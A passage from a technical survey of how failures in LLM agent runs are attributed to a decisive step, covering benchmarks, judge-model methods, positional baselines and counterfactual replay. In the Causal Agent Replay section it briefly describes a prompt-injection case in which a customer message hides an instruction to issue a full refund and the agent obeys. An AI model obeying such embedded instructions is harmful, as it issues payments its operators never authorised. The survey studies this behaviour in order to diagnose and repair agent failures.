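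Many tasks also have several valid plans, so an agent that departs from the supplied plan has not necessarily made an error. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty in realistic tasks, though it hardly arises in their own, where looking up the wrong word would usually give the wrong total. *Agent Planning Benchmark* accepts a plan that differs from its reference if the plan is feasible and meets the task's constraints. This is fairer than requiring a match, but it relies more on the judge model to recognise an unfamiliar plan that would work.

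A more basic objection is that real agents revise their plans as they act. *WebDART* (2026) describes a web agent that divides a task into navigation, information extraction and execution, and revises this division as new pages reveal filters or shortcuts. Its success rate was up to 13.7 percentage points higher than those of earlier agents on a benchmark of complex web tasks. The gain comes from the whole system, so it does not show how much replanning contributed, but it suggests that an agent held to its initial plan may be a poor model of one that can revise it.

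Writing a complete plan and choosing the next step draw on somewhat different abilities. In *Agent Planning Benchmark*, GPT-4o wrote a correct complete plan in 19.5% of cases, but chose a correct next step in 57.6% of cases when it could see the results so far. GPT-5 scored 74.5% and 77.4%. A test of complete plans would therefore greatly underestimate how well GPT-4o would plan in an agent that decides one step at a time.

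More reflection does not always improve step-by-step decisions. When Qwen3-VL-235B reviewed its own work using the benchmark's list of error types, its share of correct complete plans rose from 29.3% to 58.0%, but its share of correct next steps fell from 78.0% to 74.0%.

An experiment could allow for replanning by giving the agent a new correct plan after every observation. This would show how the agent performs with an ideal planner throughout the run, not only at the first step. But someone would need to know the right plan for every situation the agent might reach, including those created by its own mistakes.

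## How well can a model find the step that caused a failure by reading the log?

Failure attribution is the task of naming the decisive step of a failed run, and sometimes also the responsible agent or the kind of error. On the oldest benchmark, the best method as of October 2026 picks the same step as the human annotators in about half of the runs. Scores on other benchmarks range from zero to 80%. Much of that spread comes from differences in how annotators defined the decisive step and how the failures arose. In some collections, a rule that always names the last step beats the judge models.

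### Four definitions of the decisive step

Researchers define the step that caused a failure in at least four ways. To see how the definitions differ, suppose the lamp shop splits the work between a refund agent and a checker, and the customer again wants €40 back for the cracked blue lamp.

```
1  refund agent:  get_order(7361)  →  no such order
2  refund agent:  get_order(7316)  →  line 1: blue lamp, €40, with customer
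                                      line 2: red lamp, €40, in warehouse
3  refund agent:  "The blue lamp is line 2."
                  draft_refund(7316, 2)  →  draft: red lamp, €40
4  checker:       "The draft matches the request."
                  send_refund()  →  sent, cannot be recalled
```

- The first error is at step 1, where the refund agent swaps two digits of the order number. It corrects the number at step 2.
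- The first error from which the agents never recover is the misreading at step 3. Barke and colleagues gave their annotators this definition.
- The earliest step whose correction would have reversed the outcome is also step 3. Correcting step 4 would have saved the run too, but it comes later. This is the definition in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), the paper that introduced the Who&When benchmark.
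- The earliest step after which failure is inevitable is step 4, because until then someone could still have discarded the draft. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, define the decisive step as the smallest *t* for which every possible continuation after step *t* fails.

The choice of definition can also change which agent is responsible. Chen and colleagues say that if a later component is supposed to catch a mistake and misses it, the decisive step is the missed check. Under their definition, the shop should work on its checker. Under the two definitions that lead to step 3, it should work on how the refund agent reads records. *DCFA* (2026) prefers the correction-based definition because it identifies the most useful place for a repair, though in this log either repair would have worked.

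Both definitions point to step 3 here, but they give different results when a run contains two independent errors. Suppose the refund agent had also drafted the payment to a closed bank account. The customer would have got their money only if both the lamp and the account were corrected. The misreading would still be the first error without a recovery, but no single correction would reverse the outcome, so under a strict interpretation the run would have no decisive step.

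Real annotations differ in the same way. In the Magentic-One run where Barke and colleagues blamed an invented file path, the Who&When annotators had marked an earlier step, a failed PDF download from which the agents recovered.

### Does every failure have one cause?

Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* that the question of which step caused a failure often has no single correct answer, because people disagree about what the agents should have done. In their example, the agents start by writing code. One analyst considers that step an error because they expected a web search first, while another considers it acceptable.

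MP-Bench is a collection of 289 runs by teams of agents. Three experts with at least five years' experience in AI read every run independently. They marked each step that they thought had contributed to the failure, gave a reason, and wrote down what the agent should have done. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, 16.2% were marked by all three, 27.8% by exactly two, and 56.1% by only one.

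The experts could mark as many steps as they liked, so some of them may simply have reported more minor errors than others while agreeing about the main one. Annotators who have to choose one step agree more. In the first round of labelling by Chen and colleagues, Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, was 0.64 for the step and 0.72 for the agent. Qi, Yin and colleagues asked three annotators for the earliest mistake responsible for each failure, and at least two chose the same step in 98.2% of customer-service runs and 91.9% of coding runs. Which step was the single cause is probably debatable in a sizeable minority of failures, but less often than the 56.1% suggests.

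In and colleagues also changed the scoring. They ran each judge model three times, ranked the steps by how often the model selected them, and compared the result with a ranking based on how many experts had marked each step. Their measure, nDCG, gives most weight to the top of the list and equals 1 for a perfect ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on hand-built teams of agents and 0.79 on automatically assembled ones, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for random guesses. Combining models from different companies raised the best scores to 0.50 and 0.82.

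The paper concludes that models can already attribute failures and that earlier benchmarks understated this ability. This may be partly right, since a benchmark that accepts only one answer will mark some defensible answers wrong. But a ranking score also gives credit for a partly correct list, which exact accuracy does not. Because the two scores are not comparable, the experiment cannot show how much of the apparent improvement comes from accepting several causes.

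### Scores on natural failures

Who&When contains 184 failed runs, 126 from automatically generated teams of agents and 58 from hand-built ones. The paper tested three ways for a judge model to find the error: reading the whole log at once, reading it step by step until it found an error, and repeatedly deciding which half of the remaining log contained the error. The judge correctly named the responsible agent in at most 53.5% of runs and the exact step in at most 14.2%. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1 did not solve the problem.

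TRAIL is harder to score this way because its annotators labelled every error they found. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, reduced the labels to one step per run and tested GPT-4o on 143 runs. GPT-4o came within two steps of the chosen error in 18% of runs and never named the exact step. This is weak evidence against judges in general, because GPT-4o is an old model and 81.1% of these runs contain several labelled errors, so it could have found a genuine error and still been marked wrong.

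Some judges fail because the log omits information they need. Who&When records what each agent wrote but not the full input it received. Chen and colleagues examined its 184 runs and estimated that nobody could reliably identify the cause of failure from the log in at least 21% of them. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failed runs from two multi-agent systems and one software agent. Its logs include the prompts, earlier messages and tool results that each component received before it acted.

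They gave these logs to a judge that could look up parts of the record. With full logs, the judge named the exact step in 30.3% of runs and the responsible agent in 65.9%. When the researchers removed the inputs and the description of the system, those figures fell to 17% and 54%. The judge was also given the correct answer to each task. Without that answer, step accuracy was 26.1%. In runs by Magentic-One, step accuracy was 8% when the decisive step came in the first third of the run and 52% when it came in the last third, probably because a bad early decision only becomes visible when a later step depends on it.

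By October 2026, scores on Who&When had risen considerably. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared eight methods on the same runs with the same models. The paper's own method, also called DeFA, first maps which earlier steps each step took information from. It then lists suspicious steps, traces where each one's information came from and how later steps used it, and asks a judge which correction would have made the run succeed.

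In one run, the agents had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. The browsing agent retrieved the right table at step 12. At step 16, another agent overlooked *Demon Slayer*, which was tenth in that table, so the answer at step 19 was five instead of six. DeFA connected the three steps and correctly identified the misreading at step 16 as the cause of the failure.

The table shows three of the eight methods, all running on the model GLM-5.2. The last column comes from 300 text runs in Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark.

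| Method | Who&When, exact step | Within one step | Within three steps | Who&When Pro, exact step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the whole log | 17.9% | 46.7% | 68.5% | 69.7% |
| AgentRx | 38.6% | 51.6% | 67.9% | 68.0% |
| DeFA | 52.7% | 57.1% | 71.7% | 80.3% |

Most of the difference between the methods on Who&When disappears if a near miss counts as correct. A plain judge often names a step close to the right one. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it came within three steps slightly more often than DeFA, in 72.8% of runs compared with 69.0%. For a developer who will read the surrounding steps anyway, the more elaborate methods may add little. However, a near miss is easy in a short run, and runs by the automatically generated teams average only about nine steps.

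Newer methods also use fewer tokens, the units of text that a model processes. *CoLFA* (2026) starts from the final result and works back through the handoffs between agents, so the judge reads only the relevant steps. On Who&When and a benchmark of longer runs, it beat the most accurate competing method by 1.84% to 3.26% while using 66% to 90% fewer tokens.

### Why scores are higher on injected failures

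The same methods score much higher on *Who&When Pro* than on Who&When, probably mainly because of how its failures were produced. It contains 12,326 failed runs. According to *ReCast* (2026), the researchers injected an error into one step of a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed. This makes the labels much more reliable than ones inferred after a failure, because the researchers know which step they changed. But an injected error may look different from one an agent makes itself.

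*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found such differences in Who&When Pro. One part of the dataset consists of 311 runs by ALFAgent, which plays text-based household games. ALFAgent's steps after the injected error contain no written reasoning, so always naming the last step with reasoning is right in 99.7% of these runs. A simple classifier that looked at the words in each step, without comparing them with the rest of the run, found all 311 errors. In another part, with 3,276 runs by the agent framework smolagents, a classifier of the same kind found 95.2% of the errors.

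General judge models made little use of these clues. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 scored between 56% and 59% on the ALFAgent runs. But models that Xu and Gao trained on the benchmark's labels scored at least 99.7%. When Xu and Gao filled in plausible reasoning after the error, the trained models' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, while the untrained judges' scores fell by at most 9. The trained models had largely learned to detect where the reasoning stopped, which would be useless on ordinary failures.

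The benchmark AFTraj, which tests whether a model can find the first faulty turn, includes both injected and natural errors, so results on the two can be compared directly. A classifier that saw only the words of the current turn scored 50.3% overall, the same as GPT-4.1. On the 108 injected errors, the classifier scored 65.7% and GPT-4.1 scored 48.1%, but on the 55 natural errors the classifier scored only 20.0% and GPT-4.1 scored 54.5%. Some of this difference may be due to the type of task, since all the coding failures were injected and most of the natural failures came from tasks with tools.

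*CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves the single-agent runs of Who&When Pro out of its tests because scores on them are "nearly saturated". Xu and Gao's results suggest that the high scores are due more to those particular runs than to the task being easy. Injected errors are not always easy to find, either. In runs where Bi and colleagues had inserted faults, a plain judge named the right step in only 2% to 4% of cases, and their tool AgentScope did so in 28% to 31%.

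### What AgentRx adds to a judge

AgentRx, the method that Barke and colleagues published with their 170 labelled failures, collects evidence before it asks a judge model for a verdict. It works in five stages:

1. It converts the log into a common format, so that the same code can handle different agents.
2. It uses a language model to write constraints, which are statements that should be true if the agent is working properly. Some come from the tool definitions and any written policy, and hold for the whole run. Others come from the task and what has happened so far.
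3. It checks each step against the constraints that apply to it. Every constraint has a guard, which determines whether it is relevant to the step, and an assertion, which the step either satisfies or violates. Code checks exact conditions such as a missing argument, and a language model checks conditions that depend on meaning.
4. It records the violations in a log, each with its step number and the evidence.
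5. It gives the judge the task, the run, the violations and the checklist of questions about the nine causes. The judge names the first step whose violation is enough to explain the failure, and then the cause. It can disregard a violation that the context shows to be a false alarm.

In symbols, the violation log for a run is

V = {(k, C, e) : constraint C applies at step k, and evidence e shows that step k violates it}

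In the lamp log, one constraint could have the guard "this step drafts a refund" and the assertion "the chosen line contains the product that the customer reported as damaged". Step 3 violates it, and the evidence is the order record, which lists the red lamp on line 2. In a real example from τ-bench, an agent told a customer that 11 T-shirt options were available. AgentRx generated a constraint that counted the options in the tool's result, and the count did not match the agent's number.

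Barke and colleagues compared AgentRx with a GPT-5 judge that received the same run and the list of causes but no violations or checklist. The table gives the share of runs in which each found the exact step. AgentRx can write its constraints once, after reading the whole run, or again at every step.

| Runs | Judge alone | AgentRx, constraints written once | AgentRx, constraints written at every step |
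|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (39) | 29.9% | 42.7% | 39.3% |
| Flash (42) | 80.2% | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| Magentic-One (44) | 32.6% | 36.4% | 35.6% |
| Earlier collections (45) | 51.9% | 50.4% | 61.5% |
| **All, weighted by runs** | **48.8%** | **52.4%** | **54.3%** |

The gain of about five percentage points, or nine more runs out of 170, is much smaller than the paper's headline improvement of 75%. The 75% figure is a relative gain over an adapted Who&When judge, which was weaker than the GPT-5 judge in the table. It is also based on the best version of AgentRx for each group of runs. For Flash, that version includes the checklist but no violations. Flash runs have a median of three steps, so even a random guess would often be right.

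AgentRx is unlikely to be too expensive to use. With GPT-5, a judge alone cost $0.05 per run, and AgentRx with constraints written once cost $0.18. Generating the constraints accounted for about 81% of that $0.18. Writing new constraints at every step costs more because it needs more model calls. A human annotator took 20 to 24 minutes per run.

The typical mistakes come from violations that are real but do not explain the failure. In one Flash run, a database query failed because the database's endpoint had a fault. Most of the recorded violations concerned the choice of query and cluster, which drew the judge's attention away from the system failure. In a Magentic-One run, the coordinating agent planned as if it had downloaded a PDF when it had not. AgentRx treated a safety filter that blocked the agent much later, at step 51, as the cause, although the block was a consequence of the earlier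 error.

AgentRx also often gets the kind of error wrong. With violations and the checklist, it named the right cause in 47% of the τ-bench failures and 42.4% of the Magentic-One failures. On τ-bench, it never identified under-specified requests, the most common cause of failure there. Similarly, DeFA found the right step in 80.3% of runs on Who&When Pro but chose the right kind of error, from a list of 18, in only 41.0%.

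A judge can miss planning errors far more often than execution errors. On τ-bench, a judge with only the checklist recognised 5.6% of the intent–plan misalignments, where the agent's plan was wrong, and 75.0% of the adherence failures, where the agent departed from a correct plan or a rule. Barke and colleagues explain that the judge used adherence failure as a catch-all category. When it was also given violations, the judge recognised 61.1% of the misalignments and 66.7% of the adherence failures. Only six of these runs were misalignments, so the percentages are rough, but they suggest that a team using a judge with only the checklist will overcount execution errors and undercount planning errors.

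### A model trained for the task

*AgenTracer* trains a small model, with 8 billion parameters, for failure attribution. To create the training data, the researchers replayed failed runs with changes to find the decisive step, and inserted faults into successful runs. They trained the model with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. It outperformed Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on Who&When by up to 18.18%.

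AgenTracer identified the exact step in 42.9% of the runs by automatically generated teams and 20.7% of those by hand-built teams. Its score across the whole Who&When benchmark was about 36%, close to what AgentRx achieved with larger models from 2026 and well below DeFA's best result. Without being given the correct answer to the task, it scored 37.3% on the automatically generated teams. Although part of AgenTracer's training data had inserted faults, its success on Who&When is unlikely to come from the kind of shortcut that Xu and Gao's trained judges learned, because the failures in that benchmark arose naturally.

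### How much does the position of the step explain?

A method can also score well without reading the log if the decisive step usually comes at the same point. Naagarajan and Streif studied this with open models such as Llama 3.1 working as customer-service agents on τ-bench. In three groups of failures, always choosing the last step was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time. A GPT-4o judge was less accurate on all three.

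The rule works because most of these failures ended with the agent handing the customer over to a human without finishing the task. Nothing the agent had done made success impossible, so there was no decisive step in the sense of a point after which failure is inevitable. By convention, the researchers labelled the step where the agent gave up, which was usually the last one. Some of the runs were also very short, and 14 of the 34 failures in one group had only one step.

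Naagarajan and Streif then checked how many failures had a point of no return. They replayed each run up to a given step, applied the correct actions from there, and tested whether the shop's or airline's database could still reach the right final state. In 66 of 596 failures (11.1%), it no longer could after a certain step. The share was 36.4% for airline tasks and 2.3% for retail tasks. When they tested the positional rules on 38 failures with a confirmed decisive step, the best rule scored 44.2%, about the same as random guessing (42.5%).

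Most agent failures could still have a decisive step despite these results. On the newer τ²-bench, GPT-4.1 passed a point of no return in 87.4% of its failures on telecom tasks. The results also don't show that judges can't read logs, because a judge that looks for the original mistake will disagree with a label placed where the agent gave up, even if it understands the run perfectly. When the researchers told the model Mistral Small that the label belonged there, its accuracy rose from 41% to 85% in one group and from 5% to 31% in another.

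Naagarajan and Streif propose reporting how far a method beats the best positional rule on the same runs. They call this the positional lift:

L = accuracy of the method − accuracy of the best positional rule

One rule always names the first step, another the middle step and a third the last. To avoid favouring a rule that fit by chance, evaluators can choose the best one on half of the runs and score it on the other half. In the group where Mistral Small reached 31%, always naming the last step was right in 67% of runs, so L = 31 − 67 = −36 percentage points. The judge had improved a great deal but still did worse than a rule that ignored the log's content.

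They applied the same calculation to published results on Who&When from the attribution methods AgenTracer, RAFFLES, CORRECT and CHIEF. For automatically generated teams, the best rule is to pick the first step, which is right in 15.9% of runs. For hand-built teams, the best rule is to pick the last step, which is right in 12.1%.

| Method | Teams of agents | Accuracy | Gain over the best rule, in points | 95% interval |
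|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAFFLES | automatic | 51.6% | +36 | 25 to 46 |
| AgenTracer | automatic | 42.9% | +27 | 16 to 37 |
| CORRECT | automatic | 38.1% | +22 | 12 to 33 |
| Best original Who&When judge | automatic | 25.4% | +10 | −1 to 19 |
| CHIEF | hand-built | 29.3% | +17 | 2 to 31 |
| RAFFLES | hand-built | 27.6% | +16 | 2 to 29 |
| AgenTracer | hand-built | 20.7% | +9 | −5 to 21 |
| CORRECT | hand-built | 17.2% | +5 | −7 to 17 |
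| Best original Who&When judge | hand-built | 8.6% | −3 | −14 to 7 |

RAFFLES has a clear advantage on both automatic and hand-built teams. AgenTracer and CORRECT have one only on the automatic teams, and CHIEF has one on the hand-built teams. The original judges may have done no better than a positional rule. There are only 58 hand-built runs, so a real but modest advantage could easily go undetected.

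The gain also depends on the baseline. On the automatically generated teams, always naming the second step is right in 26.0% of runs, which is better than the best original judge. Measured against this rule, AgenTracer's gain falls from 27 to 17 points, and RAFFLES still leads by almost 26. On the hand-built teams, the best such rule is to always name the ninth step, which is right in 13.4% of runs.

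Deng and colleagues do not report a positional baseline, but these figures give a rough one. Always naming the second step in automatic runs and the ninth in hand-built ones would be right in about 22% of the 184 runs. With GLM-5.2 as the model, DeFA scores about 31 points above that baseline and AgentRx about 17 above, while the judge that reads the whole log at once scores about 4 points below. Who&When Pro needs a much higher baseline, because just over half of its text runs come from smolagents, and in 52.1% of those the injected error is at the last step.

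## Can rerunning the agent from a changed step establish the cause?

Rerunning an agent from a changed step can show that the step affected the outcome, which reading the log cannot do. It gives much weaker evidence of where the failure began, or of whether the agent planned badly, misread something or made a mistake carrying out its plan, because the same correction can fix runs that failed for different reasons.

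### Restore, change, continue, compare

The technique, counterfactual replay, has four stages:

1. Restore the environment and the agent's history to the moment just before the chosen step.
2. Replace one thing there, such as the action, the observation that preceded it or the plan.
3. Let the same agent continue on its own, several times.
4. Restore the same moment again, put the original action back, let the agent continue as many times, and compare the two success rates.

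For the lamp log with the wrong digit, the shop would restore a copy of its order system, replace `refund(7316, 2)` with `refund(7316, 1)`, and see how the agent finishes the conversation.

The last stage is a control, because agents behave partly at random and a second attempt may succeed whatever anyone changed. *Repair or Resample?* repeated 54 successful runs by teams of agents three times each, with the model at the setting meant to make its output least random. Of the 162 repeats, 85 failed. The paper also restarted 536 failed tasks from the beginning, with no diagnosis and up to three attempts each, and 6.90% succeeded. One of these tasks was to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023. The agents never found the weather records, but in one rerun they guessed 30% from general knowledge, and the automatic check accepted it.

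Replay reduces this noise by keeping everything before the chosen step unchanged. The researchers fed the recorded model outputs and tool results back to the agents up to the step that annotators had marked. The same failure then recurred in 80.78% of attempts, compared with 67.97% when the agents started from scratch. A single correction at a step that showed symptoms of failure rescued 20.15% of the runs, while restarting once from a random step rescued 3.73% and restarting once from the last step rescued 1.31%. Only the corrected runs received advice on what to fix, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of choosing the right step from the benefit of the advice.

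### How much responsibility does a step bear?

Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, give every step of a failed run a causal responsibility score of 0 or 1. A language model proposes three small corrections to the step, and the score is

CRS(step *i*) = max over *k* = 1, 2, 3 of S(*i*, *k*)

where S(*i*, *k*) is 1 if the run succeeds with correction *k* at step *i*, and 0 otherwise. One success in three is therefore enough. If several corrections work, the method keeps the one closest to the original wording. It found a working correction for 555 of 1,299 failures (42.7%) in arithmetic, programming, web questions and medical browsing.

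The score does not control for luck. Suppose an agent would recover from a given point 20% of the time without help. If the model makes its later choices afresh in each rerun, there is about a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) that at least one of three useless corrections will appear to work.

Many of the successes were also predictions. Runs on the web and medical tasks couldn't be repeated exactly, so a language model judged whether the corrected run would have succeeded. When the team checked 30 repairs on each of the two benchmarks by hand, they confirmed 90.9% and 86.2%. The model that wrote the corrections also had access to the right answer, though it was instructed not to use it directly. Removing the answer lowered the repair rate by 21 percentage points on SealQA Hard, the set of web questions, where the full method had repaired only 21.9% of failures. Some of those corrections probably depended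 more on the answer than on any understanding of the error.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) measures how much changing a step changes the probability of failure. The software supports five interventions: ask the agent to make the same decision again, force a particular action, replace an observation, edit the history, or switch to another model from that step on. It bases its attributions on repeating the decision. If the failure becomes much rarer when the agent decides again from the same information, the outcome depended on that decision.

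Redrawing one decision also redraws every later one, so an irrelevant early step can appear important only because the agent gets a second chance at the step that mattered. Shah's rule selects the latest step at which redrawing still makes a statistically clear difference, called the point of commitment. In one demonstration, a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent decides to obey it and then calls the refund tool. The call causes the harm, but the agent has already committed itself by then, so the method attributes the failure to the decision.

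Some failures need two errors. Suppose that each of two steps goes wrong 30% of the time when the agent redraws it, and that the run fails only if both go wrong. These numbers match the expected total in one of Shah's tests. The chance of failure is then:

- 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 if the agent redraws both steps.
- 0.3 if one error stays and the agent redraws the other step.
- 1 if both errors stay.

Keeping the first error raises the chance of failure by 0.3 − 0.09 = 0.21 when the agent redraws the second step, and by 1 − 0.3 = 0.70 when the second error stays. The first step's Shapley value is the average of the two, 0.455. The second step has the same value, so together they equal 0.91, the whole rise from 0.09 to 1. Testing the steps one at a time would give 0.91 for the first step, because redrawing it also redraws the second, and 0.70 for the second step. Those add up to 1.61, which is impossible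 because the whole rise is only 0.91.

Shah's estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for two steps and about zero for a third, irrelevant one. This is good evidence that the arithmetic works, but Shah validated the method only on small artificial models whose causes were known in advance, so these tests don't show how well it finds the cause of a real agent's failure.

### Scoring a diagnosis by whether it works

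In October 2026, Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, used replay to test how well 13 models diagnose failures. The failures were 62 runs, 66 steps long on average, in which a small model had done back-office work for a simulated online shop. Each diagnosing model read the whole run, knew that it had failed, and named one step and one replacement action. The original agent then continued from there five times. The researchers also replayed its original action at the same step and let it continue five times from that. The score is

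causal repair = success rate after the replacement − success rate after the original action

The subtraction matters because the agent still succeeded in 27.7% of continuations when Canale and Soulis reran it from a random step without changing anything.

Grok 4.7 had the highest score, 51.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 40 to 63. Claude Haiku 5.5 had the lowest, at 32.3. None of the 78 differences between pairs of models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the results don't support a ranking. The models' settings also differed. The Claude models ran below their highest level of reasoning, and Haiku gained 15.2 points when the researchers raised it, which is most of the 19-point gap between the lowest and highest scores. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model.

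In one run, for example, the agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries. It issued the last of several refunds at step 42, emailed the customer at step 43 and declared the task finished at step 44. The automatic check found one fault, a missing or incomplete email.

| Proposed change | Successes after the change | Successes after the original action | Causal repair, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
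| Step 43: send a different email (seven models) | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| Step 43: send a different email (two models) | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +60 |
| Step 34: look up an order (two models) | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| Step 34: look up another order (one model) | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
| Step 42: refund €12.26 instead of €2.66 (one model) | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

The original refund at step 42 was evidently right, since the check found no errors in the refunds, and changing it made every continuation fail. In the control for that step, which restored the correct refund, the agent had to write the email again and passed the check in three of five runs. It could apparently write a complete email but had failed to do so the first time.

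Five continuations provide limited evidence about a single run. Even if a change made no difference, a split as uneven as 5 of 5 against 1 of 5 would occur about 5% of the time, and one as uneven as 3 of 5 against 0 of 5 about 17% of the time. The averages over 62 runs are much more reliable than any one row of the table.

The benchmark also covers only failures that usually recur when the agent tries again. Canale and Soulis kept a run only if the agent had failed at least two of three fresh attempts at the task and then succeeded in at most one of five restarts from an early step. They also looked for such failures in a stronger agent, Qwen 3.8 Flash, but found only three candidates in 210 attempts, and the agent usually succeeded when restarted on each of them. Occasional failures may therefore make up a larger share of capable agents' failures, and they are the hardest to diagnose by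 rerunning.

### One repair, four causes

Replacing `refund(7316, 2)` with `refund(7316, 1)` would refund the customer for the right lamp in four of the five lamp logs. The agent planned badly in one of those four, misread the record in another, typed the wrong digit in a third and invented a lookup in the fourth. The correction would score highly in all four replays, so the shop would still not know whether to rewrite its policy, its order record or its refund tool.

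A successful rerun can mislead about which step caused the failure, as well as about the kind of error. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40. Either making it read the policy or correcting the amount would repair the run. They accept both repairs because an operator mostly wants to know whether a correction works, but say that a study of why agents fail also needs labels. Labels and repairs can give different results. In 87% of the failures, GPT-6 Astra named the step that most other models blamed. This was the highest rate of any model, but it ranked eighth at repairing the failures.

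To learn what kind of error occurred, the experimenter has to change something narrower than the action. In the log with the wrong digit, the shop could keep the sentence "Refund line 1" and have the agent rewrite only the call. If the agent now usually refunds line 1, the error was in execution. In the badly planned run, the agent should keep refunding line 2 under the same test until someone changes the plan. In the misread run, correcting the belief that the blue lamp is on line 2 should be enough to correct the refund. These predictions assume that the written reasoning determines the action, but the experiments on tool calls showed that it doesn't always do so.

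ReplayRCA can't run such a test because its replacement actions can't carry a plan. Canale and Soulis delete explanatory text from each replacement action so that a diagnosing model can't pass advice to the agent.

### Editing the plan and leaving the actions free

*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does edit plans, in teams where one agent, the orchestrator, makes the plan and instructs the others. It divides a failed run into trials, each beginning with a new plan, because each plan may have failed in a different way. For each trial, a language model suggests what went wrong and rewrites either the plan or one instruction. The team then continues from that point three times, and a judge model checks whether the agents followed the edited plan or instruction.

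The result falls into one of four classes:

- Validated: at least two of the three runs succeed.
- Partially validated: fewer than two succeed, but in at least two the agents follow the edit and get more than 20% further through the task's milestones.
- Refuted: the agents follow the edit in at least two runs, without that much progress.
- Inconclusive: anything else.

Ma and colleagues tested 234 edits to runs by Magentic-One, a team of agents that used GPT-4o. Across three sets of tasks, 49 diagnoses were validated, 16 were partially validated, 46 were refuted and 123 were inconclusive. The inconclusive cases often involved sensible plans that the agents couldn't carry out. In one run, the browsing agent received an edited instruction to jump to the bottom of an article, where the needed link was. It had no command for that, so it scrolled down one screen and never reached the link. After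 the researchers added the command and improved how the agent handled PDF files, three previously inconclusive cases could be solved by editing instructions alone.

Rerunning the agent can also help rule out a wrong diagnosis. In one case, a model blamed a failure on the browsing agent's inability to find a data file, although the agent had already opened it. Telling the agent to open the file again changed nothing, which is fair evidence that the diagnosis was wrong.

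DoVer compares the edited runs with the original failure. It doesn't rerun the unedited plan, so luck may account for some of the validated diagnoses. Adding the control from ReplayRCA would turn it into a reasonable test for planning errors, although none of the methods described here runs that test in full. The experimenter would restore the run to the moment before the plan, insert the original plan in half of the continuations and a corrected plan in the other half, and leave every later action to the agent. There are four results to look for:

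- The original plan keeps failing, and the agent follows the corrected one and succeeds. The plan was probably at fault.
- The original plan often succeeds. It was workable, so the error came later, or chance played a large part.
- The agent follows the corrected plan and still fails. Something besides the original plan is wrong, or the correction is.
- The agent doesn't follow the corrected plan. The test says nothing about the original plan, but it may have exposed a problem with execution.

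As in any experiment with supplied plans, the two should be equally long and detailed and contain the same facts.

Even if a rerun clearly shows that changing the plan fixes the failure, the agent that carried out the plan may still be partly at fault. In one Magentic-One run, the orchestrator told the browsing agent to click a control that didn't exist. The browsing agent clicked an unrelated control without reporting that the requested one was missing. Either a better instruction or a report of the problem might have saved the run.

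### Does the replay recreate the original run?

Rerunning an agent from a changed step assumes that the restored state is the one the agent was really in. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that anyone who attributes a failure to something in the agent's history should measure and report how closely a restored run matches an unrestored one. It argues that they should also run the agent from the same state with only that part of the history changed. Labeling part of a finished log doesn't show whether it caused the failure or merely accompanied it.

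They would also accept an attribution method that needs less computation if its developers had validated it against executed interventions. *DoVer*, *CausalFlow* and *Causal Agent Replay* all report executing interventions, at least in part, but none reports how often restored runs agreed with the original runs.

Their experiment shows that a restored copy can appear identical to the saved state and still behave differently from the original run. They saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools failed at random, either 5% or 20% of the time. A fixed script, with no language model, then continued from each state. Every restored copy had the same digital fingerprint as the saved state, and five copies of each state always behaved alike. But the copies behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 states at the lower failure rate and 20 of 24 at the higher one.

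The snapshot had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when a tool would fail. The original run was already partway through the sequence, but every copy started from the beginning. The copies matched each other because they all had this same error. Once the snapshot included the position, all 24 states matched the original run at both failure rates.

It is less clear how much this matters for diagnosis. The final result never changed in these comparisons, because the script retried each failed tool until it worked. Pakhomov and Nijkamp didn't measure whether the same flaw would change what a language model does. Success rates can also be compared without an exact copy. If both groups of continuations start from the same flawed snapshot, the difference in their success rates is still real, but it may describe a slightly different run from the one that failed.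 ReplayRCA largely avoids the problem because its simulated shop contains no randomness, and its software checks that every replayed observation matches the original exactly.

Exact replay may be unavailable for models hosted on a provider's servers. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same random seed to one hosted model, and none of four comparable pairs of answers matched. On a system they controlled, all 34 repeated calls matched. For hosted models, the realistic standard is that restored runs succeed about as often as original runs. Establishing this takes many continuations.

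### When a rerun is too costly or impossible

Testing every step of a 66-step run takes 660 continuations if each step gets five after a change and five after the original action. If each continuation covers half the run on average, the agent has to perform about 21,800 steps, 330 times as many as in the original run. In practice, someone has to choose a few suspicious steps first, usually by having a model read the log, and replay can't identify the cause if it lies in a step that nobody suspected.

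*Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) reduces the computation needed by rerunning only one decision. It keeps everything before the decision fixed, edits what the model can see at that point, and compares the model's decisions with and without the edit. Unrelated events later in the run therefore can't obscure the comparison. This method can show that an edit changes the decision, but not that the change would have kept the task from failing.

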